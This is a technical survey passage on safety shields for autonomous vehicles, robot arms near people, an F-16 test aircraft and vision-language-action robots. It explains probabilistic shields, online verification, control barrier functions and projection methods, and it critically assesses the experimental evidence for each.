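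Modelling all the pedestrians together would require far too many states, so the car runs a separate shield for each person nearby and may take only actions that all the shields allow. The shields could conflict, although they did not in the experiments. Their risks also add up, so if each of five shields allowed an independent 1% risk from its own pedestrian, the total risk could be 4.9%.

A program called TEMPEST computes the shield in advance. For every combination of car state, pedestrian state and pedal command, it checks whether the command passes the threshold and chooses a replacement if it does not. The result is a lookup table, so the car does not have to calculate probabilities while driving.

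Cano Córdoba compared the shield with automatic emergency braking (AEB) based on time to collision. He created 20 set-ups with random pedestrian positions and speeds and ran each for 20 seconds with AEB alone, with the shield alone and with both. When both systems triggered, AEB took priority. The table shows the averages and standard deviations.

| Measure | AEB alone | Both | Shield alone |
|---|---|---|---|
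| Time AEB was active | 19 ± 11% | 8 ± 8% | – |
| Brake pedal use (0 to 1) | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.49 ± 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.27 |
| Throttle use (0 to 1) | 0.51 ± 0.21 | 0.46 ± 0.24 | 0.40 ± 0.18 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0.49 ± 0.21 | 0.44 ± 0.18 | 0.36 ± 0.20 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 1.00 ± 0.80 | 0.93 ± 0.86 | 0.65 ± 0.65 |
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4.20 ± 1.00 | 3.95 ± 0.86 | 4.07 ± 0.96 |
| Time to collision (s) | 4.2 ± 1.8 | 4.4 ± 1.6 | 4.0 ± 2.0 |
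| Distance to goal (m) | 13.2 ± 4.9 | 14.2 ± 4.4 | 12.8 ± 5.2 |

The shield seems to give a smoother ride, but the spreads overlap widely. Average jerk was 0.35 lower with the shield alone than with AEB alone. If the runs are treated as independent, that difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. All three versions faced the same 20 set-ups, so comparing them one set-up at a time might give a clearer answer.

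The fall in AEB activity from 19% to 8% is more convincing, at about 3.6 standard errors, and suggests that the shield usually acts before AEB would. But average brake use rose from 0.39 to 0.49 with both systems, and the car stayed further from its goal. These differences could also be noise, though Cano Córdoba suggests the combination may be too cautious.

The experiment does not show whether the shield prevents collisions as reliably as AEB, which is its main gap. It measures comfort and efficiency, but Cano Córdoba gives no collision counts. His reason is that he designed the set-ups so that the car would crash unless a safety system intervened. The per-decision threshold also does not limit the risk of a whole parking manoeuvre.

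### Learning the probabilities from data

The guarantee of a probabilistic shield depends on estimated probabilities. Jansen and colleagues recorded how often other agents chose each route when the controlled agent was, for example, near or far away, and used the proportions as probabilities. Their experiments involved the game Pac-Man and warehouse robots, but they also describe a self-driving taxi whose specification limits the probability of a collision to 0.5%.

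Probabilities estimated from little data can be badly wrong. If a pedestrian never stepped into the road in 100 observations, the estimated probability is zero, and the shield would not guard against it. Newer methods use a range of probabilities and compute the shield for the worst values in that range. In this example, the standard 95% range is 0 to 3.6%.

A model contains many such probabilities, and all the ranges have to be correct at once. With 10,000 probabilities, each range needs a much higher confidence level, so the upper end rises from 3.6% to about 12%. These wider ranges make the shield very cautious unless there is a lot of data.

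Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined these ranges with their risk budget. Their shield guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, that the probability of breaking the safety rule over the whole run stays below the limit. They tested it on Pac-Man, a grid world and a media-streaming task, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields based on simple proportions often missed the required safety level with small and medium samples, while those based on ranges met it. But with too few samples, the ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each test used only 15 evaluation runs, so the theorem is much stronger evidence of safety than the test results.

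No amount of data can show that an unobserved event is impossible. The researchers must therefore assume either that they know which events can happen or that every possible event has at least some minimum probability.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies ranges to controllers that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the ranges while the controller is still learning.

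*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses data to find a probabilistic version of the safe region. From any state in this region, some strategy keeps the machine inside it for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The method assumes that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known functions, and it determines the weights from the data.

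The certificate requires two independent sets of data, one to find a candidate region and one to check it. If researchers used the same data for both, they might select a region that looked safe only by luck. Even with the certificate, the controller can't choose freely among the allowed actions for N steps, because each action counts as safe only if suitable actions follow it. The separate 10% risks added up for the same reason.

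Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out, while staying within limits on position and speed throughout training. With each of two learning algorithms, adding the shield raised the number of runs without a violation from 9 of 30 to 30 of 30. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm but fell from 23 to 20 with the other, probably because the shield sometimes blocked the fast movements the car needed. The researchers tuned the safety margin by hand instead of deriving it from a confidence level, so the 30 clean runs are ordinary test evidence. They show with 99% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of runs would violate the limits.

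Some of these methods need data that nobody can collect in real traffic, such as thousands of samples of a child running in front of a car. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, which is possible only in a simulator. Their stated confidence covers errors from limited sampling, but not differences between simulated and real pedestrians.

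## Checking that a car or robot arm can still stop

A shield needs neither enormous tables nor estimated probabilities if it examines only the situation the machine is in. In *online verification*, the shield checks each planned movement while the machine is running. It repeats these steps in every cycle:

1. Compute every place that other road users, or a person's body, could occupy over the next few seconds.
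2. Take the first part of the main controller's plan and append a complete stopping manoeuvre, called a *fail-safe trajectory*.
3. If the combined movement stays clear of all those places, start it.
4. If it doesn't, continue with the movement that passed the check in the last cycle, including its stop.

### Keeping a stop in reserve

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and checks its plan every half second. A pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the car's path. Suppose also that pedestrians can walk at up to 2 metres per second in any direction.

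The main controller commands the car to hold its speed. If the car does so for half a second and then brakes to a stop, it travels 15 metres in 2.5 seconds. The pedestrian could walk 5 metres in that time and enter the path 16 metres ahead of the car's present position at the nearest, so the plan passes. Half a second later, the pedestrian hasn't moved and is 15 metres ahead. The same plan would again take 15 metres, but the pedestrian could now enter the path 11 metres ahead, so the check fails. The car therefore carries out the stop it checked in the last cycle and comes to rest 5 metres before it would draw level with the pedestrian. This stop is still safe because the earlier check covered everything the pedestrian could do until the car stood still.

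The car can then drive past slowly. At just under 5 metres per second, it can drive for half a second and stop within another second, before the pedestrian could cover the 3 metres to its path.

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, prove by induction that this procedure keeps a car safe. The car starts from a standstill, which counts as safe. Suppose it is later carrying out a movement that passed the check, and so ends in a verified stop. If the next plan also passes, the car switches to it and again has a verified stop at the end. If the next plan fails, the car completes the old movement and stops. In both cases the car has a safe stop available in the following cycle, so it stays safe however long it drives.

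The movement has to end in a state that is safe indefinitely, because the prediction covers only a few seconds. Pek and Althoff call such states *invariably safe*. A standstill qualifies only where stopping is not itself dangerous. A moving car is also in such a state if it keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front, calculated much like the RSS distance.

### Computing where things could be

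The *reachable set* of a machine or another road user is all the states it could occupy within a given time. Like the reachability software for grids, the shield uses a simpler set that is certain to contain the true one. This can make the shield too cautious but not unsafe.

The simplest such set is a box, which stores a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. Boxes are quick to compute but fit badly when something turns. Suppose a robot's hand is somewhere inside a 10-centimetre square, and the arm swings through 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the tilted square has twice its area. If the arm swings through another 45 degrees and the program encloses the tilted box in a new one, the new box has four times the area of the original square, even though the hand is still somewhere inside a 10-centimetre square.

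A *zonotope* avoids this growth. It is the shape that a point can cover by moving along several line segments in turn, and a program can rotate or stretch it exactly by doing the same to each segment. But each new disturbance adds segments, so the program must regularly replace them with fewer, which enlarges the set again.

The number of road users also affects the computing time. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore start with a quick, coarse and cautious calculation, and refine it if time allows. The plan is safe if the coarse sets stay clear; otherwise, a finer calculation may still show that it is safe.

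A fail-safe trajectory that brakes gently is more comfortable, but it makes the shield reject more plans because other people have more time to move before the car stops. A car at 50 kilometres per hour stops in about 3.5 seconds if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and in about 7 seconds at half that deceleration. A pedestrian who can walk at 2 metres per second could be anywhere within 7 metres after the shorter stop and within 14 metres after the longer one, which is four times the area. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 metres per second squared as a compromise.

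### Test drives and recorded traffic

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek and Althoff later tested their version on a BMW 7-series as part of Pek's doctoral work at the Technical University of Munich.

The car's ordinary planner aims for a comfortable ride and considers only the most likely movements of other road users, while the shield predicts every movement that traffic law allows them. The shield then looks for the last point on the planned path from which the car could still avoid a collision, and starts the fail-safe trajectory there so that it intervenes as late as possible.

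The shield first checks whether braking is enough. If it isn't, the car may swerve into a neighbouring lane, which it can often start doing later than braking. With the limits used in the tests, a car travelling at 13.9 metres per second has to start braking about 28 metres before a stationary obstacle, but can wait until about 17 metres before it to swerve. The program plans the motion along the road and then the sideways motion, which turns the task into two *convex* optimization problems. Computers can solve these quickly and without getting stuck on a poor solution.

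Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, describes 127 tests of a BMW over two days on a fenced track, in weather from sunshine to heavy rain. In some tests, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam car in its lane. In one of these, the BMW accelerated to about 10 metres per second, and the shield stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In another test, a vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. When the researchers barred it from the shoulder in a similar test, it braked instead. It also swerved around a pedestrian who stepped into its lane.

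The car avoided a collision in every test. The checks took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three scenarios for which Pek and Althoff give times. But the other moving vehicles existed only in the car's software, and the pedestrian was a foam dummy with simulated movements. The tests therefore show that a real car can follow the computed escape manoeuvres, but they are weak evidence that its sensors would notice a real cut-in soon enough.

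To find out how often the shield would intervene in ordinary driving, Pek and Althoff recorded four trips by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich. They later checked the driver's commands as if they had come from a main controller. On the trip with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed. The table shows the causes they found.

| Cause | Failed checks | Intervention justified? |
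|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Optimization program found no solution | 14 | No |
| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

The trips averaged 23 minutes, so the failed checks add up to roughly 23 seconds of driving. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff conclude that the shield is not overly cautious. However, they count an intervention as justified if the shield was uncertain about the surroundings, even though the road may have been clear. Only 29 of the 101 failures involved an identified hazard. More than half of the unjustified ones came from missing right-of-way rules, which the researchers could add. They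 also cannot tell from a recording how the drivers behind would have reacted to the extra braking.

Prediction and planning each took less than 21 milliseconds on average in this traffic, which is fast enough for the program's quarter-second planning steps.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee *legal safety*, meaning that the car does not cause an accident as long as others obey traffic law. Pek and Althoff criticize RSS for relying on other people's common sense, but their own shield makes similar assumptions. For example, it ignores vehicles behind the car in the same lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance. However, their prediction can adjust when a road user breaks a rule.

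The guarantee also requires correct limits on sensor errors. Pek derived these limits from the standard deviation of each measurement. If the limits are one standard deviation either side and the errors are normally distributed, about a third of the errors would fall outside the limits, and the proof would not cover them.

The check does not depend on how the plan was made, so it can also be used with newer kinds of driving software. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model makes the driving decisions while a separate calculation keeps a fail-safe solution ready. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each driving behaviour to supply both a planned path and a fail-safe path, and checks the fail-safe path against the worst-case positions of other road users.

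### Robot arms beside people

A robot arm can usually stop much faster than a car, but people work within its reach. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set out how robots may share a workspace with people, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 now includes its rules. One main approach is *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot must stop before a person can reach it. The other is *power and force limiting*, in which the robot may touch a person while moving, but only below limits on force, pressure or energy.

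With the first approach, the required separation depends on how long the arm takes to stop. Suppose its hand approaches a person at 1 metre per second and needs 0.15 seconds to stop, and the position measurements are 0.05 seconds old. ISO 13855, a European and international standard for placing protective equipment, assumes that people approach at 1.6 metres per second. In the combined 0.2 seconds, the person could cover 32 centimetres, while the hand travels 7.5 centimetres as it stops. The two must therefore be about 40 centimetres apart, plus a margin for measurement errors. If the hand moves twice as fast and slows at the same rate, the required separation rises to 86 centimetres.

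A stopped arm counts as safe because it can no longer drive into anyone. The stopped state is both the starting point of the induction proof and its fallback. A person could still walk into the arm, but in the proof, that is not harm caused by the robot.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents a shield called SARA that also allows gentle contact. It encloses each robot link and each body part in a *capsule*, a cylinder with rounded ends. Two capsules touch only if the distance between their centre lines is at most the sum of their radii, so the check is very fast. The person's capsules grow with time to cover every movement at up to 1.6 metres per second, as well as measurement errors and delays.

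If contact is possible, the shield checks whether the robot could trap the person against a table, a wall or another part of the arm. A trapped hand can't be pushed out of the way. Experiments cited by Thumm and colleagues found that an impact must be 5 to 20 times faster to cause a critical skin injury when the body part is free than when it is trapped. Trapping is possible only if the person could touch both surfaces, the gap between them could be narrower than the body part, and the robot could be moving towards the other surface. The shield then compares the robot's kinetic energy with a limit that depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and the type of contact. For a sharp edge hitting a hand, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand is free and 0.02 joules if it is trapped.

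These limits cast doubt on a simpler rule in the standard, which treats any contact with a blunt robot as safe if the robot moves more slowly than 0.25 metres per second. Thumm and colleagues calculated that their robot has an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms at one contact point. Its energy at 0.25 metres per second is ½ × 4.26 × 0.25², or 0.13 joules. That exceeds the limit of 0.11 joules for a blunt impact to the face. It is also more than six times the limit for trapping a hand with a sharp edge, although the rule doesn't cover robots with sharp edges.

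To measure how much work the robot could still do, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stopped arm. They then simulated the arm's movements with different safety methods. The table shows how much of its planned path the arm completed with each method, relative to an arm with no safety method.

| Method (blunt tool) | Path completed |
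|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before possible contact | 59.2% |
| SARA, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| SARA, distinguishing free from trapped contact | 92.6% |

The third method is the earlier version of the shield, which prevents all contact while the robot is moving. Most of the improvement over it comes from permitting gentle contact, and the rest from detecting when a person could be trapped. The SARA check took 0.41 milliseconds on average. On a real Schunk arm, which checked its plan about 167 times a second, SARA completed 93.7% of the path, while the earlier version completed 55.9%. The simulated and real results agree, which is reassuring because people may behave differently beside a moving arm than beside a stopped one.

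The team also pressed the arm, fitted with four tool shapes, against a sensor that imitated five body parts, and all 100 force measurements stayed within the limits. To test collisions where the body part is free to move away, they had the arm strike a pendulum, which never received more energy than the shield allowed. In the pressing tests, the researchers entered the person's position by hand, so those tests did not check whether the robot would locate a real person correctly.

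Some of the energy limits are less certain than the measurements. For sharp tools, the researchers assume that human skin resembles the animal dewclaws used in injury experiments. The limits for blunt tools come from the standard, which is more cautious, so the table allows a wedge-shaped tool to strike a free hand with 2 joules but a blunt one with only 0.49. The shield limits only the initial impact, so a separate system has to detect the contact and release a trapped person, which took up to a tenth of a second in the tests.

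### Replacing, masking and projecting commands

A post-shield can correct an unsafe command by *replacement*, which substitutes a verified action such as the fail-safe stop, or by *projection*, which changes the command to the nearest safe one. Pre-shields use a method called *masking*.

In the earlier highway example, the network outputs an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, but the gap of 90 metres is too short for that. Replacement makes the car brake, and masking lets it hold its speed. Projection would let it accelerate at about 0.46 metres per second squared, the most the safety condition permits.

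Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, use projection for a simulated vehicle steering around obstacles. For a proposed command u, the shield finds the safe command ũ closest to it, minimizing ‖u − ũ‖. A command is safe if it leaves the vehicle at least its braking distance from each obstacle. The braking distance is mv²/2F, where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed and F its maximum braking force. If a load makes the vehicle a fifth heavier, its braking distance also grows by a fifth, so the shield must use the new mass to remain valid. The next section covers the barrier functions behind this condition.

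Projection changes each command the least, but it has disadvantages for learning. It leaves the machine at the edge of the safe set, so the next command may need correcting too. It also turns many different commands into the same movement. In the highway example, proposed accelerations of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second squared are all reduced to 0.46 and earn the same reward, so the network cannot learn from the reward which command was closest to being safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own experiments, suggests projecting to a point some distance inside the safe set and learning that distance.

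Masking avoids wasting training on refused commands, but the shield has to compute the whole set of safe actions before the controller chooses one. This is easy with three actions but hard with continuous steering and acceleration, so researchers have used masking mainly in games and grid worlds. Newer versions handle continuous commands by rescaling the controller's output to fit the safe set. "Full acceleration" then means the strongest acceleration that is currently safe, and different outputs still produce different movements.

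Replacement is the simplest to compute because the shield only has to check the proposed action and have one safe alternative ready. It also performed better than projection and masking in the survey's benchmarks. But on the highway, choosing the best permitted action earned about 5% more reward than replacing refused actions with braking. The two results are compatible because the highway network got its shield only after training, while the survey examined how controllers learn with one. The survey recommends more research on why the methods affect learning differently, so its ranking may not hold for other tasks.

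*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) applies replacement to a simulated arm that learns beside a person. The network may propose any action, and the shield checks the movement repeatedly while the arm carries it out. If the person comes too close, the arm stops before a collision could occur. Thumm and colleagues report that the shield is less restrictive when it checks more often than the network chooses actions. It can let an action begin and interrupt it later, instead of rejecting the whole action for what might happen near its end. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this design to other kinds of robot.

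In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning with Formal Methods*, Krasowski (2024) found that shielded controllers for cars and ships typically learned at least as fast as unshielded ones penalised for unsafe behaviour. But she notes that a shielded car may take longer to reach its goal because it has to let others pass, and that a poorly written specification may permit only standing still.

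All three methods need at least one safe action in every state the machine can reach. In online verification, the fail-safe trajectory provides one. The shield by Kim and colleagues returns the safe action nearest to the proposed one. They instead prove before deployment that a safe action always exists.

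## Limiting continuous commands with barrier functions

A shield that replaces commands does nothing until the last safe moment and then brakes hard. If it hands back control as soon as the danger has passed, the machine can jerk back and forth as control switches between the two controllers. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) warn in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that this rapid switching, called *chattering*, can occur when a method applies its safety condition only at the edge of the safe region. Their method gradually tightens the limit on the command as the machine approaches the edge. Hobbs and colleagues say the use of run-time assurance is growing partly because such filters change commands smoothly and as little as possible.

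### The barrier condition

A *control barrier function* h gives each state a number, which is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The shield permits a command only if h falls no faster than α·h:

ḣ ≥ −α·h

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the edge, where h is large, but not at all at the edge, where h is zero. If h always falls as fast as the condition allows, it shrinks exponentially, as h(0)·e^(−αt), and never reaches zero. A function is a valid barrier only if, in every state, the machine can carry out at least one command that meets the condition.

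Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which constrains h only at the edge. They consider machines that move according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·u, where x is the state and u is the command. For these machines, the condition is linear in u, so projecting the requested command, u_req, to the nearest permitted one takes only a small optimization problem called a *quadratic program*:

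minimize ‖u − u_req‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)·u) ≥ −α·h(x)

The program can also include goals that it can relax when they conflict with fixed requirements. In the 2016 work on adaptive cruise control, the driver's chosen speed is a goal that can be relaxed, while the distance to the car in front is a fixed requirement. Behind a slow car, the program slows the car below the chosen speed to keep the required distance.

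### A braking example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from these papers. A car is d metres from a wall, moves towards it at speed v and can brake at b. Let h = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would remain if the car braked to a stop now. If the car accelerates at a, then ḣ = −v − v·a/b, and the barrier condition becomes

a ≤ b·(αh/v − 1).

At d = 60 metres, v = 20 metres per second and b = 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so h is 20 metres. With α = 0.5 per second, the car must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or harder. With α = 1, it may hold its speed but not accelerate. The table also shows where a car holding 20 metres per second would have to start braking.

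| α (per second) | Highest permitted acceleration at 60 m | Braking starts at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 m/s² | 80 m |
| 1 | 0 m/s² | 60 m |
| 2 | 5 m/s² | 50 m |
| 10 | 45 m/s² (no practical limit) | 42 m |

A shield that switches to full braking would start at 40 metres and immediately brake at 5 metres per second squared. With α = 0.5, the braking builds up from zero and peaks at about 3.7, while with α = 1 it peaks at about 4.7.

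In the model, every positive α prevents the crash, so the choice is mainly between intervening early and braking hard. A low α gives a gentle ride but interferes with driving that would have been safe. As α rises, the shield leaves the main controller alone for longer, then steps in more abruptly, almost like a switch. In practice α also has an upper limit, because a computer updates the command only at intervals. Between two updates Δt seconds apart, h can shrink by a fraction of about α·Δt. At ten updates a second, an α much above 10 could take the car past the edge of the safe region in a single step.

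Outside the safe region, h is negative and the same condition requires it to rise. Ames and colleagues point out that this drives the machine back after noise or a modelling error pushes it out. But the machine needs some control force in reserve to recover. In the example, a car at 39 metres has h = −1, and with α = 1 it must brake at 5.25 metres per second squared. If its brakes can deliver at most 5, no permitted command exists. If the designers chose 5 as a cautious value for brakes that can deliver 8, the car can recover.

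### Finding a valid barrier function

The function in the example works because it includes the car's stopping distance. Using the distance to the wall alone, h = d, fails because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the acceleration, so the condition only requires that v not exceed αd. With α = 1, a car 20 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second meets this condition, although it needs 40 metres to stop.

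An aircraft or a robot arm usually has no such simple formula. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, note that systematic methods exist for machines with unlimited control force. With limited force, finding the largest safe region generally means solving a partial differential equation, and the computation grows too quickly with the number of variables, as it does for grids.

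Several limits can also conflict, as separate shields for two pedestrians can. An aircraft near both a no-fly boundary and its lowest permitted altitude has to use the same lift to turn and to stay above that altitude. A level turn at a bank angle φ needs a load of 1/cos φ g. At 75 degrees this is 3.9 g, so a pilot with a limit of 4 g has almost no extra load available for pulling up.

*Backup methods* avoid the search for a formula by starting from a manoeuvre known to end safely, as online verification does. In every cycle, the shield simulates this manoeuvre from the current state for a fixed time. It records the smallest safety margin along the way and how far inside a small set of indefinitely safe states the manoeuvre ends. h is the smaller of these two margins. If h is positive, the machine can still complete the manoeuvre safely.

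Unlike the pass-or-fail check on a fail-safe trajectory, h also shows how much margin is left, so the shield can intervene gradually. The simulation includes the limits on control force. Several safety rules can be combined by taking the smallest of their margins. The resulting safe region may be smaller than necessary, because a different manoeuvre might work in states where this one fails.

### Guardrails on an F-16

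To use a backup-based h in the quadratic program, the shield must calculate how h changes with every variable in the state, which is slow for an aircraft. Singletary and colleagues developed a shield called Guardrails that avoids this calculation by blending two commands:

command = (1 − λ)·(pilot's command) + λ·(backup command), with λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the blending starts. If β is 1, the backup's share of control is 5% at h = 3, 37% at h = 1 and 100% at h = 0. Unlike the quadratic program's correction, this share doesn't depend on the pilot's command, so near a limit the blending also weakens commands that would steer the aircraft away from that limit.

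Singletary and colleagues had already used the method on a quadrotor, which stopped from over 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a virtual fence. They then tested it on the X-62 VISTA at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024, and published the results in 2026. The X-62 is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates with support from Calspan and Lockheed Martin, according to Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force*. As far as they know, Singletary and colleagues were the first to use a barrier-based controller on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

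AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes separate dogfight tests in which machine-learning software flew the VISTA, with safety pilots on board who could disengage it. In the Guardrails tests, which covered 14 scenarios over five flights, the main controller was a human pilot told to try to break the limits.

The permitted load range was 0.2 to 4 g. Guardrails cut off any command outside this range, without using a barrier function. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the command stayed within the range, but the measured load overshot it by fractions of a g. The model represented the aircraft's response as a simple lag, but the real response is more complicated.

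The altitude floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling was 22,700 feet. Starting just under 21,000 feet, the pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot pitched away from the ceiling, λ quickly fell to zero.

**Geofence.** The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. Such a turn takes a lot of space. At an illustrative speed of 200 metres per second, a 60-degree bank gives a turning radius of about 2.4 kilometres. In the test, the pilot flew straight at the fence, and Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot tried to roll towards the fence for about 25 seconds, but Guardrails, with λ close to 1, held the aircraft on course.

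Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot dived towards the fence to reach it and the altitude floor at about the same time. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees while keeping it above the floor, and the test ended when the pilot took over. In another, the pilot spent ten minutes repeatedly trying to break the limits. The aircraft never crossed the fence or the floor, though the load again slightly exceeded its limits.

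The tests also exposed weaknesses in the design. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently as λ rose and fell. A steeper blending function would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot less control near the limit, and the team prioritized the pilot's control. Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the altitude floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which Guardrails could not prevent because it did not control airspeed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle of the wings to the airflow.

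The proof treats the aircraft as a single point, with no wind and with its nose always aligned with its direction of travel. The flights are therefore important evidence that the method works despite these simplifications, but there were few of them. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes, despite the small load overshoots. If these had been random trials, 14 successes would show only that the failure rate was below about 28%, with 99% confidence. Singletary is the chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety technology.

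### Robots that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs movements for a robot. It learns from demonstrations and may complete its task while knocking over everything in the way. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe a shield called AEGIS, which they present as the first to combine control barrier functions with such a model. It works in four steps:

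1. A separate vision-language model names the object most likely to obstruct the robot.
2. A detector finds this object in the image, and depth measurements locate points on its surface.
3. A program encloses the points in the smallest possible ellipsoid. Another ellipsoid encloses the robot's gripper.
4. A quadratic program adjusts each command, using the distance between the two ellipsoids as h.

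Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles near the target object or in the robot's path. The main controller was the model π0.5. AEGIS reduced collisions and helped the robot complete more tasks, partly because without it the robot often knocked obstacles in front of the object it was supposed to pick up.

Three later systems extend the protection. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks an obstacle as it moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats every object as an obstacle except the one the robot is reaching for, which it identifies from the part of the image that π0.5 is processing most strongly.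 The table shows the percentage of simulated runs with each result, first without and then with the shield.

| Shield | Obstacles | Collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Still | 82.9 → 31.1 | 57.8 → 67.5 | – |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 76.9 → 8.8 | 49.1 → 55.5 | 18.3 → 52.1 |
| Agarwal | Mostly moving | 65.6 → 27.3 | 62.9 → 61.4 | 29.4 → 50.4 |
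| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76.3 → 26.9 | 69.4 → 69.1 | 21.4 → 55.8 |

The collision rates can't be used to rank the shields because the rows use different definitions of a collision. Agarwal, for example, counts any run in which the obstacle shifts by more than a millimetre as a collision. If only direct contact with the robot counts, the rate falls from 53.9% to 13.2%.

Wilkinson and colleagues compared their shield with AEGIS under the same rules. Their shield had about a third as many collisions (8.8% against 27.0%), but AEGIS completed more tasks (68.1% against 55.5%). The two completed about the same number of tasks without a collision. Much of the safety improvement came from protecting the held object. Without that protection, the collision rate rose to 23.3%.

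Tests on real arms are much smaller. Agarwal's arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 90 such experiments. The arm completed the task in 11 runs with the shield and 13 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues showed a real arm moving a banana into a bowl twice while a person and a ball got in its way, but they give no collision rate.

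In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier filter on a real Franka arm with an obstacle always blocking its direct path. Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle every time. With it, there were no collisions in 240 runs with familiar obstacles. But the filter also pushed the arm into positions that models trained only on ordinary demonstrations had never seen, and these models often failed to continue. Trained this way, π0.5 completed only 5% of its tasks with the filter, and GR00T N1.5 completed 40%.

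Huang and colleagues then replaced most of the ordinary demonstrations with varied ones, in which the arm reached its goal by different routes. The success rate rose to between 65% and 90%, still without collisions. The filter was still necessary, because without it the retrained π0.5 avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

### What is proved and what is learned

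The barrier calculation in these systems is proven, but it relies on a description of the scene that comes largely from neural networks and camera measurements. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and the ellipsoids completely enclose both. Their program can break the second condition because it removes errors by discarding the 20% of surface points furthest from the obstacle's centre, and some of those points may be real. They attribute the remaining collisions to such perception errors and to parts of the arm that the shield does not cover.

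The proof by Wilkinson and colleagues covers the whole arm. They divide the space around the robot into small cells, mark the occupied ones and solve Poisson's equation to get a smooth function h that is zero on every obstacle and positive in the space between them. The proof guarantees safety if the map includes every obstacle and the arm accurately follows the commanded speeds. In the simulations, some obstacles were never visible to the cameras, and held objects sometimes slipped in the gripper.

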